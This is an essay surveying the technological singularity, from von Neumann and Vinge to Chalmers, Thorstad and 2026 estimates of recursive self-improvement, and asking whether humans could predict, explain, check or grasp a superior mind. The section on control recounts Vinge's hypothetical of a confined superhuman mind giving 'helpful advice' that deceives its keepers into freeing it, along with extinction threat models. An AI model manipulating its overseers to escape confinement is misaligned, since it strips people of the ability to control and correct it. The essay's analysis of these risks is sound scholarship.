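# The technological singularity and whether humans could comprehend a vastly superior intelligence

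## What the singularity is, and four meanings of "cannot comprehend"

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes change so fast or so strange that earlier ways of forecasting fail. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the term its present sense. Most people who use it are thinking of an artificial mind, though Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) also allowed for computer networks that "wake up", people joined closely to computers, and biological improvement of the brain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence, the kind of mind whose arrival would bring about the singularity, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

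Writers on the singularity often add that such a mind would be beyond human comprehension, and some fear that it would end the human race. They developed the claim about comprehension over about thirty-five years, with rather different worries, and did not all mean the same thing by "comprehend".

### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary's account of a conversation. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled talking with his friend von Neumann, a founder of game theory and modern computing, about the ever faster progress of technology. It seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", a point past which human life could not continue in its familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or not well-behaved, as 1/x is at zero.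 Ulam gives the remark one sentence and does not mention thinking machines.

Von Neumann's own writing from those years also supports this. His Fortune essay *Can we survive technology?* (1955) discusses the atomic bomb and the climate, among other subjects. In a passage excerpted in *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, he blames the crisis on the speed and scale of progress. The effects of technology had grown as large as the globe, so there was no new territory left to absorb further acceleration. The crisis he describes does not require a mind superior to ours.

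In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, it would design even better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He opened the paper by declaring that man's survival depended on building one early, though he wanted it docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

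Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he expected his own theory of how groups of brain cells work together to explain part of its behaviour. He offered no forecast about the later machines, which ultraintelligent machines would design, and asked who he was "to guess what principles they will devise".

Vinge came to the question through a story he could not write. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he recalls writing "Bookworm, Run!" in 1962, as a high-school senior. Its hero is a chimpanzee whose brain is linked to a computer. The important story was to be the sequel, with a human hero. In a note after the story, Vinge says he never wrote the sequel, and that when he once tried something similar, the editor John W. Campbell sent it back with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." A novelist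 can describe a starship without knowing how to build one, but to portray a superior intellect he has to supply its thoughts, and he has only his own to draw on. Vinge drew a general lesson from this, that a bright man like Mark Twain could predict television but a dog never could.

Vinge published the idea in the magazine Omni in January 1983. The text is in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*. He wrote that once we create intelligences greater than our own, history will reach a turning point "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", and we will no longer be able to understand the world. He added that writers who want to set a story more than a century ahead need a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

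Vinge's 1993 essay, which he presented at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, turned this idea into a thesis. Vinge thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind. For Vinge, superhumanity is "the essence of the Singularity", and without it we would merely get more technical riches than we could absorb. He describes the event as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He says science-fiction writers, whose job is to work out what technology may do, felt this first, as "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set such things millions of years away, and a galactic empire might have seemed a matter for posthuman beings, but now even an interplanetary empire seemed to lie beyond the wall. Relying largely on the trend in computer hardware, Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

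This is the event horizon thesis, the claim that people cannot foresee what lies beyond the creation of superhuman intelligence. It is named after the boundary around a black hole, from behind which no signal reaches an outside observer. In a 2001 interview with the magazine Locus, Vinge explained that the creative impetus would no longer come from humans, so the result would be "in some sense unknowable". He agreed with von Neumann that the future beyond this point would be unknowable, but gave a different reason.

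Vinge was not consistent about how strong the thesis is. In a message to a mailing list, *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) reduced his view to two points: superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for some years, and it would yield progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This is a good deal weaker than claiming that the progress would be impenetrable. In the same discussion, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) questioned the timing in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*. He observed that most thoughtful people will grant that a billion years of technology could produce descendants we find very hard to envision, but few would endorse Vinge's timetable of superhuman machines within a few decades and a transformation within a few years of that.

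Vinge's 1993 essay also makes some predictions about life after the singularity. He expects that minds will communicate at bandwidths far above speech and that parts of a self can be copied and merged. He thinks our best guesses will come from considering "strong superhumanity", a mind better than ours in kind and not only in speed. So he evidently believed we could foresee something about such minds. Finney (1998), writing in the same debate, compared us to ants, which may be as far below us as we would be below such minds but can still predict some of what humans do.

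Novelists found ways around the wall. According to the SF Encyclopedia, Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) shows the singularity through characters who watch it from outside and keep their essential humanity, while Vinge's own *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) puts its characters in suspended time and skips the event. Both novels keep the superior mind offstage, which seems to support Campbell's point. The wall prevents a detailed account of such a mind's individual choices, but it is less clear that it prevents a general description.

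### Three schools that do not fit together

By the 2000s people were using "singularity" to mean all three of von Neumann's acceleration, Good's explosion and Vinge's wall. In an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (MIRI, 2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky separated them into three schools, each with a moderate core claim and a strong one.

The school of *accelerating change*, whose best-known advocate is the futurist Ray Kurzweil, holds that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. In the strong form of this view, change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so we can predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including artificial intelligence, will arrive.

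The core claim of Vinge's school, the *event horizon*, is that minds better than ours will make a future different in kind, and far weirder than most science fiction. The strong version holds that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because only a mind of equal intelligence could predict what a superhuman intelligence will do, just as only a player as strong as Deep Blue could predict that chess computer's moves.

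The *intelligence explosion* school, which includes Good and Yudkowsky, holds that smarter minds get better at making minds smarter, creating a feedback loop. The strong version of the claim is that this loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction and produces superintelligence before it reaches any physical limit.

Yudkowsky points out that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. The clash between smooth curves and the event horizon is an example. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099, and suppose smarter-than-human machines arrive in 2050. From 2050 onwards, the curve depends on what those machines do, including which chips they design, how quickly they design them, and whether they keep making chips at all. A forecast for 2099 therefore requires predicting forty-nine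 years of decisions by superhuman minds, which nobody at our level can do according to the strong event horizon thesis. A forecaster who accepts that thesis has to end the curve in 2050, because extending it further assumes that something important about those minds is predictable.

The same extrapolation conflicts with the strong explosion thesis, which holds that progress would speed up to the pace of transistors and depart from the old curve. The explosion thesis is also in tension with the event horizon thesis, because it predicts that superhuman minds will go on improving themselves until physics stops them, while the event horizon thesis holds that we cannot predict what such minds will do.

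Vinge avoids the contradiction because he used the hardware trend only to estimate when the singularity would arrive, and claimed ignorance only about what would happen after that.

Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, later counted nine meanings of the term in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. He found the same three main groupings and noted that even Vinge's essay uses several meanings. He gave two possible causes for the "prediction horizon", rapid change or the emergence of superhuman intelligence. If rapid change is the cause, we might still understand events afterwards, as historians do. Only the second cause bears on whether the human brain is capable of understanding them.

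### Predict, explain, check, grasp

Even if we ignore speed, "we could not comprehend it" can mean at least four things. We can distinguish them with an ordinary example, in which a patient with a worn-out hip goes to a surgeon whose reasoning she cannot follow.

The patient cannot *predict* the surgeon, which would mean foretelling her particular choices, such as the implant and the angle of approach. Nor can the patient *explain* the surgeon, which would mean saying afterwards why she made those choices. When the patient reads in her notes that the surgeon switched to a cemented implant halfway through, she has no idea why. The patient also cannot *grasp* the surgeon's thinking, which would mean having the concepts the surgeon uses, about load, bone growth and the wear of joint surfaces. But the patient can *check* the surgeon's answer, which means telling whether it was right, whether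 or not she understands how the surgeon found it, because three months later she can walk to the shops without pain.

So a person can fail at three of the four and succeed at the last. Other people around the same operating table show that other combinations are possible too. A theatre assistant who has stood beside this surgeon two hundred times may be able to predict exactly which instrument she will ask for next, yet be unable to explain why and grasp little of the operation. A fellow surgeon has every concept she has and is still surprised when she switches to cement, though he can explain the switch once he has seen the bone. He grasps her whole plan but may be unable to check whether this new model of implant will last twenty years, because nobody has had one in for that long.

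Explaining and grasping are the hardest pair to separate, because if a reason depends on concepts I lack, it seems I cannot give that reason. But explanations can be more or less detailed. Once the patient has been told that her bone was too soft to hold the implant unaided, she can correctly say why the surgeon used cement, even though she would fail an exam on the subject. The surgeon is another human, though, and it is an open question whether every mind has such a simplified version of its reasons to offer.

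Checking a result afterwards also has limits. The patient can judge the operation by how much pain she has and how well she walks. But she could not have judged the plan before the operation, and she cannot tell now whether the implant is slowly shedding metal or whether she needed surgery at all. Being able to recognise success afterwards is much less useful when mistakes are slow to show or impossible to undo.

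Good's refusal to guess at the principles of later machines concerns prediction, and so does the strong event horizon thesis with its chess computer. Vinge also presents his dog as a case of failed extrapolation, but the dog presumably could not predict television because it has no concept of a broadcast, which is a failure of understanding. Mark Twain, by contrast, had the concepts he needed. The dog example is persuasive because of this deeper failure, but Vinge uses it to support a thesis about forecasting.

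### The argument as a chain

Put in order, the line of thought that runs from a clever machine to human extinction has four steps:

1. Minds far beyond ours will arise.
2. We could not comprehend them.
3. Therefore we could not control them.
4. Therefore we may die out.

In "Bookworm, Run!", Vinge's first published treatment of the theme, a general says most of this. He argues against repeating the chimpanzee experiment on a man because nobody can outthink something that is by definition smarter, and because the slightest instability in the person chosen would mean "the death or domestication of the entire human race". He decides to go ahead after learning that the Soviets have wired up a dog.

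The catastrophe the general fears in his speech depends on the mind's character as well as its intelligence, but the four steps leave out character. The same is true of the earliest version of the worry in Good's work. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) expected that an "explosion" of machine design might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Vinge called physical extinction one possibility and perhaps not the scariest. Neither Good nor Vinge derives extinction from incomprehensibility alone.

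The step from not comprehending to not controlling is just as open to objection. The patient fails to comprehend her surgeon in three senses, yet she has a fair amount of control. She can refuse the operation, get a second opinion, or choose another surgeon if her neighbour's operation went badly. Most of that control depends on somebody being able to check the surgeon's advice or results. Vinge and the engineer Eric Drexler disagreed about whether such checks would keep people safe from superhuman machines. Drexler proposed confining the machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge replied that a confined mind, thinking a million times faster than its keepers, would in time come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. The keepers in his example can read the advice but don't foresee that following it will free the machine.

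This ambiguity can lead to faulty arguments about control. A successful argument that some concepts are closed to the human brain shows that we could not grasp a superior mind. An argument from chess shows that we could not predict its moves. But loss of control seems to require that we could not tell its good answers from its bad ones in time to act. Someone who establishes one of the first two claims and then concludes that control is impossible has changed the meaning of "comprehend" partway through, so the conclusion does not follow.

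## How a mind far beyond ours is supposed to arise

The claim that minds far beyond ours will arise rests mainly on Good's argument about machines that design better machines. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spells out a step that Good left implicit, reasoning that a machine more intelligent than humans can design a more intelligent machine than any that humans can design. Since humans designed the first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same is true of each successor, which is why Good called the first one "the last invention that man need ever make".

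So far this yields only a sequence of machines, each better than the one before. It doesn't settle how much better each one is or how long each redesign takes. Suppose the first redesign adds 10% to intelligence, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, halving each time. The sequence never ends, yet no machine is more than about 21% more intelligent than the original designer. Most of the serious dispute about the intelligence explosion is over whether the gains from redesigning minds would shrink in this way.

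### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers writes "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument then has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

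"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops an intelligent system from using its capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban.

Chalmers argues that human-level AI is achievable because the brain is a machine that people will in time be able to simulate closely enough to reproduce human behaviour. He also argues that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, designers with foresight should manage it much faster. He gave this second argument less weight in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), his answer to 26 commentaries, where he took seriously a point from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. Even if intelligence evolved only a handful of times in the whole universe, we would still find ourselves in one of the places where it did, so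 our existence is poor evidence that the process is easy.

Some philosophers hold that machines cannot think at all. John Searle argues that a system could duplicate all our behaviour and still have no mind. Chalmers answers that a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had a mind. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that no computation can reproduce human thought. He attributes this to quantum processes in the brain, and Chalmers sees no reason why engineers could not build those processes into a machine.

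The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first human-level machine. Chalmers calls a method extendible if its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence every day but is not obviously extendible, since getting better at it does not produce more intelligent babies. Brain simulation has the same defect, because a more exact simulation of an ordinary brain would still have ordinary intelligence. But if a machine learning algorithm reaches human level, its users can try a better algorithm or train it for longer. The step to AI+ needs only a small extension, enough to pass the most intelligent human.

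Chalmers supports the much larger step from AI+ to AI++ with what he calls the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, 49 generations are enough to multiply intelligence by a hundred. The thesis only has to hold for one kind of machine that we can build, and for as many generations as superintelligence requires.

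Chalmers offers thin evidence that each generation of machines could design a proportionately more intelligent one. His example is Alan Turing, whose capacity to design things exceeded an average person's by relatively little, yet who designed a computer where the average person would design nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad raises two good objections in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. First, this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so we can infer little from it about the fortieth generation. Second, many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have done what he did, which suggests that greater intelligence doesn't always bring greater design capacity.

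In his reply to commentators, Chalmers said he was mildly disappointed that none of them had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since his case might depend largely on it. He also passed on a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass all existing teachers. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train still better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this, presumably because a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and because brains have limits. A defender of Good's argument has to explain why machine design avoids both problems. The brain's limits are the easier problem to answer, since designers can change a machine's hardware.

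The argument does not require intelligence to be a single quantity. Chalmers restates it using any capacity that can be used to increase itself, such as programming ability, and a second capacity that we care about and that rises with the first. This exposes another gap, because programming ability might explode while the ability to settle a war or do biology barely improves. Chalmers suspects that enough capacities would rise together to make the explosion interesting, but he calls the extent of the correlation an open question.

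He thought the most likely defeaters were motivational: people might choose not to build such machines, or the machines might see no advantage in creating their own successors. When he asked cadets and staff at West Point about a possible government ban, they generally agreed that the United States would not impose one, because a foreign power would then build the machines first.

### When each doubling gets harder

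Chalmers points out that an explosion of intelligence and an explosion of speed could each happen without the other. The speed explosion is easier to calculate. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described it in 1985, and Yudkowsky gave aShort version in his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that machines with human abilities take over the research. The first doubling takes them two calendar years. They now think twice as fast, so the next two years of research take one calendar year, the next two take six months, and the next two take three. The sum 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... approaches 4, so after four years the speed would be infinite. Infinite speed is physically impossible, but Chalmers thinks the example gives some reason to expect speeds far above the human level.

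Hanson attacked the model in a mailing-list debate on Vinge's ideas in September 1998 (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He asked whose thinking was supposed to determine the doubling time. If it was all of humanity's, the doubling time should have shortened in proportion as the world's population tripled after 1930, and it had not. If it was only that of hardware researchers, he doubted that doubling their number next year would halve the time. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the passage as an illustration of positive feedback, "not a technical argument in favor of it". He granted that nothing justified continuing the doublings forever, or assuming that machines would have exactly human abilities. He still thought the scenario too cautious, because it left out any improvement in the quality of thought.

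Hanson's objection is partly about adding researchers, which is different from speeding them up. Twice as many engineers will duplicate some of each other's work, while the same engineers at double speed finish the same work in half the time. But his history suggests that each doubling may require more work than the last. If the work grows by a factor of r each time, the second doubling requires 2r years of research at double speed, which is r calendar years, and every later doubling takes r/2 times as long as the one before it. The doublings get shorter only if r is below 2, and in that case they take 4/(2 − r) years in total.

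| Growth in work per doubling (r) | Calendar years for successive doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 ... | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.125, 0.84 ... | 8 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 ... | no limit: steady doubling |
| 2.5 | 2, 2.5, 3.125, 3.91 ... | no limit: ever slower doubling |

Suppose machines do the research that makes them faster, their first doubling in speed takes two years, and each later doubling requires 2.5 times as much work as the one before. Ten doublings would make them about a thousand times faster, but would take about 67 years. If each doubling required only 1.5 times as much work as the last, the same ten would take less than eight years. Progress can therefore accelerate even as research gets harder, but whether it does depends on this factor, which would have to be measured.

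### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

Thorstad grants that machines may reach roughly human intelligence, but he denies that there is good reason to expect their intelligence to keep growing at an accelerating rate until they are hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than we are. Fast growth often stops. For example, a well-known 1960 model closely fitted the growth of the world's population and projected that it would become infinite by 2026, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

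Thorstad's central argument is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research yielded more than forty drugs approved by American regulators, but by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Chip makers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 only by adding many more researchers and much more money, while their research productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad thinks having machines do the research does not help, because good ideas get harder for them to find too.

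The chip figures weaken the argument less than they seem to. At one doubling every two years, the period contains about 21 doublings, so an eighteenfold rise works out to about 15% per doubling. That puts r at 1.15, far below 2, so the speed example still runs away in under five years. Thorstad is right that even a small rate of decline compounds, but in the example the researchers' speed also compounds, and much faster.

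The calculation assumes that every part of the work speeds up along with the machines, and Thorstad has a stronger argument against this assumption. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and one-tenth cannot, the whole process can never become more than ten times faster. Mining, generating power and building factories all take time that faster thinking does not remove. Suppose such waiting takes up a tenth of the original two years. With r at 1, the steps then shrink towards about ten weeks instead of zero, so the machines keep doubling about five times a year and their speed never becomes infinite. If the waiting also grows by 15% per doubling, the steps get shorter until the sixth, which takes about half a year, and then lengthen again. Bottlenecks and harder ideas together stop the explosion, though neither would alone. Even then, the machines become 64 times faster in about six years,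 which would matter a good deal to anyone supervising them.

Thorstad adds that limited resources and physical law will close off some routes. New chip plants cost billions of dollars, and the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Chalmers accepts that there are limits but argues that it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near them. I doubt either could be more exact, since nobody knows where the limits on intelligence lie.

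Thorstad also disputes that more computing power means proportionately more intelligence. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains. Whether gains look linear depends heavily on the scale, however. The Elo rating used in chess is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers had already warned that an argument about growing intelligence can succeed on one measure and fail on a rescaled one. Both defenders of the intelligence explosion and those who call the growth linear therefore need to say what they are measuring.

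Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom is harder to answer. Bostrom calculates how fast a system improves by dividing the effort put into improving it by its "recalcitrance", meaning the effort each unit of improvement requires. To get an explosion, he assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. In his model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. He supports this assumption by claiming that computers doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, but, as Thorstad says, the effort behind Moore's law was nowhere near constant.

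Thorstad thinks that claims of this size require extraordinary evidence. This is a fair objection to Bostrom, who expects the leap to superintelligence to take anything from minutes to years, but a weaker one to Chalmers, who allows decades. Thorstad calculates that intelligence that doubled every two years would grow a thousandfold in twenty years. He does not consider this fast enough for an explosion, but it would satisfy Chalmers's third premise, so superintelligence could still arise without an explosion.

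Economists have since built models in which diminishing returns do not rule out an explosion. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add two kinds of feedback that a single field of research lacks. Advances in one field help research in others, and a richer economy pays for more research. In their simulation, full automation of software research with 5% automation elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. However, the simulation assumes full automation of software research from the start.

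### The state of the loop in 2026

Whether self-improvement has already begun depends partly on the definition. METR (2026), a research organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, lists several meanings of "recursive self-improvement". Some people, including Elon Musk, use the term for any case where AI systems help to make better ones, and in that sense self-improvement began long ago. Others reserve it for growth faster than exponential, or for research that runs entirely without people.

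Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, uses a strict sense of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system can build its own successor with no human involved. akiranin's *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?* quotes his estimate of a 60% or higher chance that this will happen by the end of 2028. Several observers were unconvinced by Anthropic's expectations. In *RSI Is the New AGI*, Matthew Barnett, co-founder of the company Mechanize, points to shortages of data and computing power, and the management scholar Ethan Mollick sees "some marketing" alongside a lot of sincere belief.

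AI researchers use AI much more than they used to. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced an OpenAI chart that shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. Willison (2026) guesses that the steep part of the rise began when staff got access to a new model. But the chart measures only spending, and researchers might be getting their results only slightly sooner.

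*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the best attempt to measure the return. It examines when progress would speed up by itself, with no additional researchers or chips. Better training methods produce more capable AI, which helps to find still better methods, but each new method may be harder to find than the last. The paper expresses both effects as elasticities, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%, and adds them up. If a 1% improvement in methods raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1%, the acceleration sustains itself. The condition that r be below 2 is the same threshold for the simple case in which the researchers are machines and only their speed improves.

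Cunningham and colleagues then estimate where the threshold lies. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. To reach the threshold, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the actual figure since coding agents arrived is about 9%. By these estimates, the loop has about three-fifths of the strength it needs, and it has been getting stronger. They conclude that Good was wrong to write "unquestionably", because even a machine that could do all the research might run into diminishing returns or a bottleneck. Two of them, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and say that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. I take the 9% as a rough sign that the threshold is still some way off, but I would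 not base a forecast on it.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) applies the idea of a reproduction number, borrowed from the study of epidemics, to AI research. A gain in research ability brings some further gain, but part of it is lost on the way to the next system, and the remaining problems get harder. If the gain that carries over outweighs the added difficulty, the number is above 1 and gains multiply. The speed of recent progress cannot settle whether this is happening, because large budgets and many researchers can produce fast progress with the number below 1, and a loop that has just crossed 1 may at first look like ordinary progress. Laboratories that learn from one another could also cross 1 together while each remains below it alone.

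Burtsev describes a limit that Yudkowsky's example leaves out. However fast the research goes, an improvement must be built into a new system and tested before it can help with the next one. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle, a gain can at best double every six months, and the doubling time shrinks only if the cycle gets shorter. The reproduction number can also fall back below 1 as an approach to building AI runs out of easy improvements. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* makes a similar, less formal argument that models become central to building new models, but friction and repetition grow with every extra agent, so progress in hindsight looks closer to a straight line.

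Cunningham and colleagues also raise the possibility that the loop might run fast but stay narrow, with AI systems getting much better at finding training tricks without getting correspondingly better at other valuable work. This is Chalmers's worry about correlation again, in a form that people can test by comparing progress on AI research with progress elsewhere.

### What an explosion would leave open

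If the explosion happens anyway, ten doublings in the speed example would produce a machine that does in a day what takes a person nearly three years. Nobody could follow its work as it happened, and predicting what it would do by the evening might be impossible. But the example doesn't give the machine any thoughts that a human could not have had. Someone with its notes and enough time could explain its choices and check its conclusions.

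Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years, to show how much speed and numbers could do even without a better kind of thinking. He places this being many levels above us, perhaps as far as we are above a dog. Yet humans worked out the physics that the real project used, wrote it down and taught it to their students.

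## Whether a superior mind would differ in degree or in kind

The popular case that we could not understand a superintelligence rests mostly on comparisons with animals. Chalmers used a dog and a mouse to convey how far such a mind might exceed us. Vinge wrote in 1993 that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. In the mailing-list debate that Finney and colleagues held in 1998, he guessed that the coming change would be about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and added "or a goldfish" with a smiley. Others use insects. Whichever animal they pick, they reason that it cannot understand us, that we would stand to the machine as the animal stands to us, and that we therefore could not understand the machine.

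The choice of animal matters more than Vinge's smiley suggests. A dog learns its name, follows a pointing finger and predicts a fair amount of what people do, such as going for a walk when they pick up the lead. It can tell whether it has been fed, but it cannot explain why its owner leaves every morning and has no concept of a salary. A goldfish manages far less. Its lineage split from ours more than 400 million years ago, compared with only six or seven million for the chimpanzee's. Someone who says we would be like dogs therefore accepts that we could predict a good deal of what a superior mind does, whereas the goldfish comparison implies that we could predict almost nothing.

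All these comparisons also rank minds on a single scale, with the machine above us. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject this view in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. No animal has that mix of strengths and weaknesses relative to us across the full range of abilities. We might be unable to follow such a machine's mathematics and still have to correct mistakes that a child would not make.

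### What an insect can do with people

Hal Finney answered the insect comparison by pointing out that insects probably don't understand anything and may be closer to small robots. Their failure to understand humans is therefore a poor guide to whether humans could understand a superior mind. Humans do understand many things, and the worry is that this ability would fail when applied to a superior mind. A fair comparison would take something insects do well elsewhere and test whether they fail at it when dealing with humans.

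Finney compared humans trying to understand posthuman minds to insects, which have a simple model of the world built in by evolution. A butterfly finds flowers, avoids predators and rests when it needs to. Its model treats people roughly as large animals to avoid, which works because some people do try to catch butterflies. Fleas, lice and cockroaches do even better and have lived off humans for a very long time. None of these insects can predict much of what we do, but each is right about the few things its model covers. Finney concluded that we might likewise draw some simple conclusions about how posthuman minds will behave without coming close to appreciating their thoughts. He suggested that Hanson's reasoning from selection and evolution might be of this kind. For example, one could argue that if such minds compete for resources, those that copy themselves will come to outnumber those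 that don't, whatever they think about.

This is a good reply to the claim that we could predict nothing, but it is less comforting than it sounds. Finney's examples are insects that have coped well with people. Cockroaches do so because the ones that coped badly left no offspring, and humans facing a new kind of mind would not have thousands of generations to adapt. A crude model can also leave out whatever matters most. Avoiding large animals protects a butterfly from a child with a net, but not from a farmer ploughing up the meadow.

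### Faster, more numerous or better

Vinge's distinction between weak and strong superhumanity clarifies what the animal comparisons are meant to show. A weakly superhuman mind is a human-like mind run faster, while a strongly superhuman one is better in kind. To illustrate the difference, Vinge imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed and asks whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, those years would pass in less than nine hours, and the dog would presumably learn a great deal about smells but gain no human insight. Vinge adds that cleverly rewiring the dog's mind before speeding it up might produce a different result.

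Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in the way that humans are smarter than other animals. Bostrom thinks any one of these could in time build the other two. Speed might therefore matter more for a human mind than for a dog's, since a human with enough subjective years might work out how to rewire a mind to make it smarter.

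Speed alone would make a mind impossible for humans to follow in practice. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would experience a year in about 32 seconds. If its keeper took five seconds to ask a question, the wait would feel like 58 days. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out in a few weeks of outside time, and two weeks would be about 38,000 years for it. Even if it thought as a human does and wrote everything down, a person might need as long to follow each thought as the machine, by its own clock, took to have it. At that rate, someone who read for eighty years without sleeping would get through what it wrote in about 42 minutes of outside time.

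Vinge accepted that speed alone does not deepen a mind. Uploads (human minds copied into computers) that only ran faster "would not become much greater within themselves", although the outside world would see a form of superhumanity.

A million readers could keep up with the machine by dividing its notes among themselves, but each would know only a millionth of what it had done. Damien Sullivan, another participant in the 1998 debate, argued that people already divide knowledge this way. He had heard that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. Firms and markets, he argued, link ordinary minds through language, writing, money and law to produce things that no single mind could hold. A chief executive has an ordinary human consciousness but makes decisions based on a superhuman amount of work by other people. For the Moon landing, a huge organisation formed out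 of the market and dissolved when the country could not sustain it. Sullivan concluded that, in terms of superhuman accomplishments, the singularity had already happened. He expected direct links between brains to transform individual lives but leave the process above the individual level much the same.

Sullivan's examples fit Bostrom's collective form, and they show that people are not necessarily helpless before something they don't understand. No one can hold a whole 747 in mind, but mechanics inspect it, pilots fly it, and airlines stop using it if it proves unsafe. However, for each part of the aircraft there is, or was, an engineer who can explain it, so a firm is no evidence about a machine with parts that nobody could explain. Bostrom also doubts that numbers can always substitute for quality. He asks whether an office building full of literary hacks could have produced the equal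 of *In Search of Lost Time*, the work of one writer.

### What was left of "unknowable"

Vinge's critics questioned his claim that a superior mind would be unknowable. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson recounts inviting 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them before a two-week open discussion. He remarked that people had usually doubted whether anyone could build a machine equal to a human, while these critics mostly objected to the unknowability. Hanson had argued that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in some general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He gave some grounds for his contrary intuition but said that several depended on assumptions about what superhumanity would be like.

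He then fell back on a milder claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different from past progress and less knowable. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. On this view, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human mind. It would base its decisions on the output of a vast number of unconscious processes, and would seem to us like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

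A creature of that sort would be hard to understand even if we shared its concepts and could talk to it easily. An experienced nurse may know that a patient is about to get worse but be able to say only that he looks wrong. Vinge's superhuman might be in the same position with every decision it made, so that neither it nor we could explain its choices.

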